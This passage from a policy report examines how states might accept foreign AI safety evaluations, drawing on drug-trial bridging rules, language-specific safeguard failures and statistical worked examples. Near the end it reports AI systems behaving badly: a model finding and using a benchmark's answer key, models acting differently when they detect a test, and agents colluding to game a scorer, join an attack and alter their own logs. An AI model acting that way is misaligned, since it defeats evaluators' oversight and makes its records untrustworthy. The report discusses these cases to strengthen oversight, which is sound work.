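The second and third principles would give governments more evidence to share. The announcement does not specify who would choose the independent experts, what access they would have or whether one country would accept findings from another country's experts. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This offer may be more useful than the principles to a government with no laboratory of its own.

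The proposal is not yet binding. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so the AI Security Institute will probably have to keep relying on goodwill for some time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to work with them on good practice that could later inform formal standards.

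Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. China's absence from the network matters more as its models improve. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Any government can download such models and test them without permission, so access is less of a problem than with American models. But a government would still need the developers' cooperation to learn about incidents or unreleased models.

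### Proposals for mutual recognition

The preamble to the AI Act encourages the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements on the same conditions as Article 39. Under such agreements, governments accept each other's assessments. In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for how well they oversee civilian AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose production used AI from uncertified countries.

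This plan assumes that each country has an oversight system to certify. At present, the American government's frontier testing is voluntary and the British institute can't compel access, so an inspector would find few enforceable rules to assess. A certificate might also be too broad, because a country could be good at testing for hacking but have no one able to judge answers in Telugu.

Mutual recognition also removes a useful check. If the American and British institutes had accepted Singapore's first maths score, the mistake in it might have gone unnoticed. Suppose each laboratory has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. The chance that both miss it is 4% if they test the model independently, but stays at 20% if the second relies on the first. Shared methods reduce the benefit of a second test, because two laboratories that follow the same flawed instructions are likely to miss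 the same things.

Another objection is that developers could take their models to the most lenient tester. Common requirements for testers, like those in Article 39, would limit this, but someone would have to inspect the testers regularly. Secret tests are also an obstacle, because a government can't easily defend a decision based on evidence it hasn't seen.

The case for recognising another country's test results is mainly practical. Few countries can afford a laboratory that can test frontier models properly, and a developer that offers 30 days of access before release can't easily accommodate ten governments. If governments accepted each other's data but still made their own final decisions, as drug regulators do, they would avoid much of the duplicated work. The testing government would have to share its methods and detailed results, which no current arrangement obliges it to do.

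## What a state would need before accepting an AI evaluation from abroad

E5 and E17 suggest a possible rule for accepting another state's AI evaluations, with two initial requirements and a graded series of local tests. The rule is an inference from these drug guidelines. No AI regulator has adopted it, although researchers have separately proposed several of its parts.

The accepting state first checks, as in E5, whether the evidence is complete by its own standards. It then asks whether its own setting could change the result. The answers determine how much testing it has to do itself, if any.

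### Gate one: is the evidence complete?

A state can't judge whether a foreign evaluation is complete until it has decided what it requires, and many states haven't. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments tend to name kinds of test without stating what result would be acceptable. In the documents it covers, only New South Wales and India mention testing whether people can stop or override a system, and only the EU's code of practice and a British document from 2024 mention measuring how much a model helps its users. So the accepting state must first write down which dangers it wants tests for and what results would worry it.

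The tester should have done the same before starting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, the report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the danger, include a sample question with its answer, and compare the model with people where possible. A score of 60% on a virology test means little to a second state unless that state knows whether a student or a specialist would get 60%.

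The package also has to state which version of the model the tester used, which company ran the model, what the settings were, and which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues criticise reports that give results only for a model with its safeguards on, because those results understate how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the safeguards. The accepting state needs results with and without safeguards.

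A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to get a high one. The package should list the tools the model had, the number of attempts, and the instructions the tester tried and discarded. NAAIMES warns against refining the instructions on the same questions that produce the reported score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep the other 20–30% for the final result. The final score is then less precise because it is based on fewer questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the tester had kept only 25 of those questions for the final score, the interval would be about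 twice as wide.

The accepting state should also get full logs. NAAIMES recommends keeping one set of the model doing the tasks and another of the automated grader marking them, along with the code version. The accepting state's own graders can then mark a sample of the answers without running the model, much as a committee can judge from hospital records whether a trial patient had a heart attack.

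Finally, the state needs a way to check the package. ICH expects every hospital in a multiregional trial to be open to inspection by regulators. The equivalent for AI would be a right to examine the tester's records and to repeat part of the test on the same version of the model. This is difficult for the most dangerous subjects because the test questions themselves are sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive details to a third party, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the report. The Canadian government favours three levels of disclosure, for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments, and for the developer. It would let members of the international network of AI institutes receive, over a secure channel, methods of getting past safeguards. A state outside the network might see only the public version, and would then have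 to trust someone else's statement or treat that part of the package as incomplete.

Even a good package leaves the accepting state relying on what the developer told the tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest is the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An accepting state can reasonably ask which level the foreign tester reached, but it can't yet demand proof that nobody misled the tester.

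One package of evidence is unlikely to satisfy every state. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests building safety cases from modules that a developer can switch on and adapt for each jurisdiction. The tests of dangerous knowledge could stay the same everywhere, while each state added a module on, say, medical advice. As with a drug, the accepting state can ask for only what is missing, and the developer can produce it anywhere.

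### Gate two: could the setting change the result?

E5 classifies whole drugs as sensitive or insensitive. With AI it makes more sense to classify individual claims about a model, because the same model can have a dangerous skill that is the same everywhere and safeguards that work much better in English than in Swahili.

| Claim | Does the setting matter? | Local test to start from |
|---|---|---|
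| The model can do something dangerous | Very little | None |
| The model can't do something dangerous | Little, but the tester's skill matters a lot | Small rerun |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Yes, especially the language | Local-language test |
| A filter catches harmful requests or answers | Yes, especially the language | Local-language test |
| Advice on medicine or law is correct | Yes, because the right answer can differ | Test against national guidelines or law |

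A demonstration that a model can do something dangerous applies everywhere, because the weights are the same and a user in any country can write in English. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) conclude that some safety claims hold even if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, including claims that a model can do something under the conditions in which testers saw it happen. The claim that a model can't do something is weaker, since a more skilful tester might have succeeded.

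A local-language test can even be misleading about dangerous knowledge. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, 100 requests from a public collection of harmful prompts, in English and five other languages. Gaikwad excluded the 25 copyright requests from the results because the model reproduced song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. A state that tested only in Yoruba would have seen no copyright problem. The accepting state should therefore judge dangerous abilities by the strongest performance anyone has obtained in any language.

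The results for safeguards were different. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages combined. The failure rate was about 19% for requests that came with a passage of background, compared with 4% for plain requests. The experiment was small, an automated grader marked the answers, and no native speakers checked them, so the rates for single languages are very uncertain. Zero failures in 75 English requests are also compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. But the difference between English and the other languages is too large to be plausibly due to chance (p = 0.0013).

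Gaikwad used translation software, and an English-speaking criminal could do the same, so weak safeguards in Swahili are a problem for Britain as well as for Kenya. To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, a state should look at the language in which the safeguards are weakest, even if few of its people speak it. The languages its people use matter most for accidental harm, such as bad advice to someone who is ill.

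Medical advice also has to match local practice, since a malaria treatment recommended in one country could be wrong under another's guidelines. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) judges medical answers against national guidelines and measures how far their correctness drifts in an African language. It says no earlier study had done this for the kinds of model that poorer health systems can run. It also cites a test of 12 South Asian languages in which cross-language agreement on safety was only 12.8%.

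Translating a foreign test is not always enough, because its list of harms may leave out some that matter locally. Gaikwad argues that automated attacks search the listed harms thoroughly but won't reveal that one is missing, and compares this with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More readings from light-skinned volunteers would not have exposed the fault. Gaikwad proposes that every published test state which languages, jurisdictions and uses it covers and which it leaves out. An accepting state could then see where it needs requests written by its own people.

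### The ladder

ICH tells regulators to request only the extra data they need to judge whether foreign results apply to their own population. By the same principle, a state that doubts whether a foreign AI evaluation applies at home should probably use the smallest test that would settle the question.

| Test | When to use it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No local test | The package is complete, the tester has a good record and the setting hardly matters | Nothing new |
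| Small rerun | The state doubts the tester's set-up or grading | Whether the reported result is right |
| Local-language test | The result may depend on language, law or medical practice | Whether the result holds for local users |
| Full evaluation | Too much of the package is missing, or a smaller test has contradicted it | Everything the state requires |
| Joint test under one protocol | Several states face the same decision before release | Whether the result is right and whether it holds in each state |

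E5 has no equivalent of the small rerun. Repeating part of a drug trial takes months and exposes more patients to risk, so regulators inspect hospitals instead. Rerunning an AI test can be quick. Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer, and a few hundred questions would have been enough to reveal the mistake in Singapore's first maths score, which was more than 6 points too low. Tests of agents on long tasks cost much more to repeat, and rerunning a test on a closed model requires the developer's cooperation.

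A local-language test would combine translated requests with locally written ones, and native speakers would grade at least a sample of the answers.

For a full evaluation, a state without a laboratory could send the developer to an accredited one elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that Singapore proposes a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers.

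The joint test is last on the ladder because it takes the most coordination, but states have to choose it before anyone has tested the model. Under E17, the regulators agree in advance on one protocol, one main analysis and any pooling of regions. For AI, they would also have to freeze the model version and agree on how to grade answers in each language. The multilingual exercise that Vij and colleagues describe produced a common approach to such testing, but its main purpose was to improve methods. For such an exercise to support a decision, the participants would need to set the largest acceptable difference between languages beforehand.

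States can share such measurements without agreeing on what level of risk is tolerable. *Looking ahead* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that the EU's AI Office and the British institute align their methods for setting and measuring risk thresholds, with the aim of "mutual risk measurement recognition". It also lists the looser option of only sharing methods and research.

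### A worked example

Suppose testers abroad sent a chatbot 5,000 harmful requests in English, and its safeguards failed on 50 of them, or 1%. The evaluation package is complete, but most people in the accepting state speak another language, so the state tests the chatbot with 300 requests in that language.

| Local failures | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
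| 0 | 0% | Up to about 1% (one-sided) | The foreign result holds |
| 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | Probably similar, but the local rate could be much higher |
| 6 | 2% | 0.7% to 4.3% | Unclear |
| 9 | 3% | 1.4% to 5.6% | The bridge fails |

With no failures, the rule of three puts the local rate below about 1%, and the state can rely on the foreign figure. With nine failures, the whole confidence interval lies above 1%, so the foreign result doesn't apply to local users. If the true local rate were 1%, nine or more failures would occur in fewer than 1 in 250 such tests.

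The results in between are harder to use. Three failures match the foreign rate but don't rule out a local rate nearly three times as high. The state should therefore decide beforehand how high a local rate it could accept. Suppose it sets the limit at 2% and wants to be 95% confident that the local rate is lower. With 300 requests, the chatbot can pass with at most one failure, so a chatbot that is as safe locally as abroad would have only a 20% chance of passing. With 1,000 requests, it could pass with up to 12 failures, and its chance would be about 80%.

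A 300-request test is better at finding a large gap than at showing that there is none, but it can still miss a large one. If the true local rate is 3%, the interval will include 1% about one time in three.

These figures assume the requests are independent. If the testers wrote 30 attacks and varied each one ten ways, the ten variants would tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the 300 requests carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. Finding no failures in the 300 requests would then show only that the failure rate is below about 3.6%.

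Grading errors can also make a failed bridging study look successful. One automated grader caught only half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese. A grader with that miss rate would count nine failures as four or five, too few to distinguish from the foreign rate.

Failure rates abroad and at home can also differ because the mix of requests differs. Suppose the safeguards fail on 0.5% of plain requests and 5.5% of attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, whatever the language. If override attempts make up 10% of the foreign requests and 50% of the local ones, the overall failure rate is 1% abroad and 3% locally. The foreign result then seems not to apply locally, even though the language makes no difference. If the package gives results for each kind of request, the state can check for this by using the transport formula to reweight the foreign results to match its own mix.

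If the language did cause the failures, the state doesn't have to refuse the chatbot. Some drugs need only a different dose in a new region, and a developer might similarly add a better filter for the local language. The chatbot should then be tested on 300 new requests, because passing the old ones might show only that the developer had fixed those particular failures.

### Why a failure rate is not a risk

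The 1% and 3% failure rates come from tests in which every request was harmful by design. Most real requests are innocent, so neither rate is the chance that the chatbot will harm someone. Suppose people in the accepting state send the chatbot 10 million requests a day. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a 3% failure rate means 30 failures a day. In another country with as many requests, 1 in 1,000 might be harmful, and a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. Failures also differ in severity, and one usable answer about a nerve agent may matter more than a thousand about shoplifting.

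People who want harmful help don't usually stop after one refusal. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who made 300 would have a 95% chance. If the chance per attempt were 3%, 100 attempts would be enough to reach 95%. Someone using software to send requests automatically can make 300 attempts almost as easily as 100, so it matters more whether the company notices and closes the account after the first few.

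Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each refusal and may succeed sooner than this calculation implies, while some requests may never work however often someone repeats them. Gaikwad adds that an attacker isn't limited to the defender's fixed list of harms. Drug trials have no equivalent of an attacker, because nobody steers patients towards the conditions under which a drug works worst.

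A bridging test compares two settings, and failure rates are still useful for this if testers examined both in the same way. To judge the danger from determined attackers, the state should also ask how long skilled people took to get past the safeguards and whether their method then worked on other requests.

### Problems that a local test could solve

A developer can change an AI model or its filters overnight, whereas a drug remains the same molecule for as long as it is sold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

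An accepting state could name the version and safeguards it has accepted and require the developer to report any change. A new filter might require rerunning a few tests, while a new model might require a new package of evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a shared register of safety claims, in which institutes in several countries would record who had audited each claim and with what restrictions. Every state relying on an old result could use the register to find out when a model had changed.

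Frequent reruns produce false alarms, though. Suppose the state repeats its 300-request test every week and investigates whenever it finds eight or more failures, the point at which the confidence interval excludes 1%. Even if the true rate stays at 1%, the state has about a 45% chance of at least one alarm within a year. It should confirm an alarm with a second test before it acts.

Local testing can also help when the accepting state distrusts the tester, who may work for a rival government. The accepting state could recheck a random sample of the results. If the tester had falsified a tenth of them, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one false result. The state would need to run each request several times, because a model's answers to the same request can vary.

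This would catch invented results but not missing ones. A government that found a dangerous ability in its own country's model could leave that test out of the package. To find the omission, the accepting state would have to run tests of its own choosing, which again requires the developer's cooperation if the model is closed. In a joint test, both sides can at least grade the same answers and see the same logs.

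Accreditation would be a partial substitute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on their capacity for cross-border cooperation on AI. One of its criteria is whether a country's accreditation body has signed an international arrangement under which such bodies recognise each other's work. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent, which would help when the tester is unfamiliar. It would help much less when the tester is competent but its government wants to conceal something.

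### Problems that a local test would miss

Unlike a drug, an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its questions came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. Anthropic also found internal signs that a model thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, provide stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased.

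In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%, so a model that seemed to pass is far above the limit. A second state that ran the same test would probably also get about 5%, and the agreement would make a misleading result look more reliable. Adding more test requests would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

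Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving the model the same task in two forms, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and comparing its behaviour. If nobody can construct a realistic version, they would treat the claim about real use as unsettled. They also warn against letting the developer alone decide what counts as ordinary use. An accepting state can help define it, because it knows what ordinary use looks like in its own clinics and offices. A local test might therefore help, but only if the state designs it to make this comparison.

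Agents can also interfere with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They worked together on ways to fool or alter the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked.

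The most worrying finding for an accepting state is that agents looked for ways to edit or delete the records of their own actions, and some managed to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such changes, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The first gate requires full logs, but these are not enough if the agent could alter them, so the tester also needs records from a system that the agent can't reach. Blood tests served a similar purpose in the TOPCAT trial of spironolactone, showing that some patients hadn't taken the drug they reported taking.

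A local rerun with the same software could be affected by the same tampering, so inspection is more useful here. In METR's investigation, for example, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had invited them and could remove confidential information from their report. A foreign government would need a legal right to similar access, or an agreement with a state that had one.

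A more basic problem with the comparison to drugs is that harm from AI can cross borders. If Norway refuses a drug, people there are largely protected from its side effects, but if it refuses an AI model, someone abroad can still use the model to attack a Norwegian hospital's computers. Neither a perfect test result in Norwegian nor a ban in Norway would reduce that danger.

For such harms, the accepting state has to ask whether the model is safe enough in the places and languages where its safeguards are weakest. It can't learn this from its own users, so it depends on other states to test those languages and share the results. The problem is greatest for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. For these models, the results that matter are from tests without safeguards, and every state needs to see them before the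 release.
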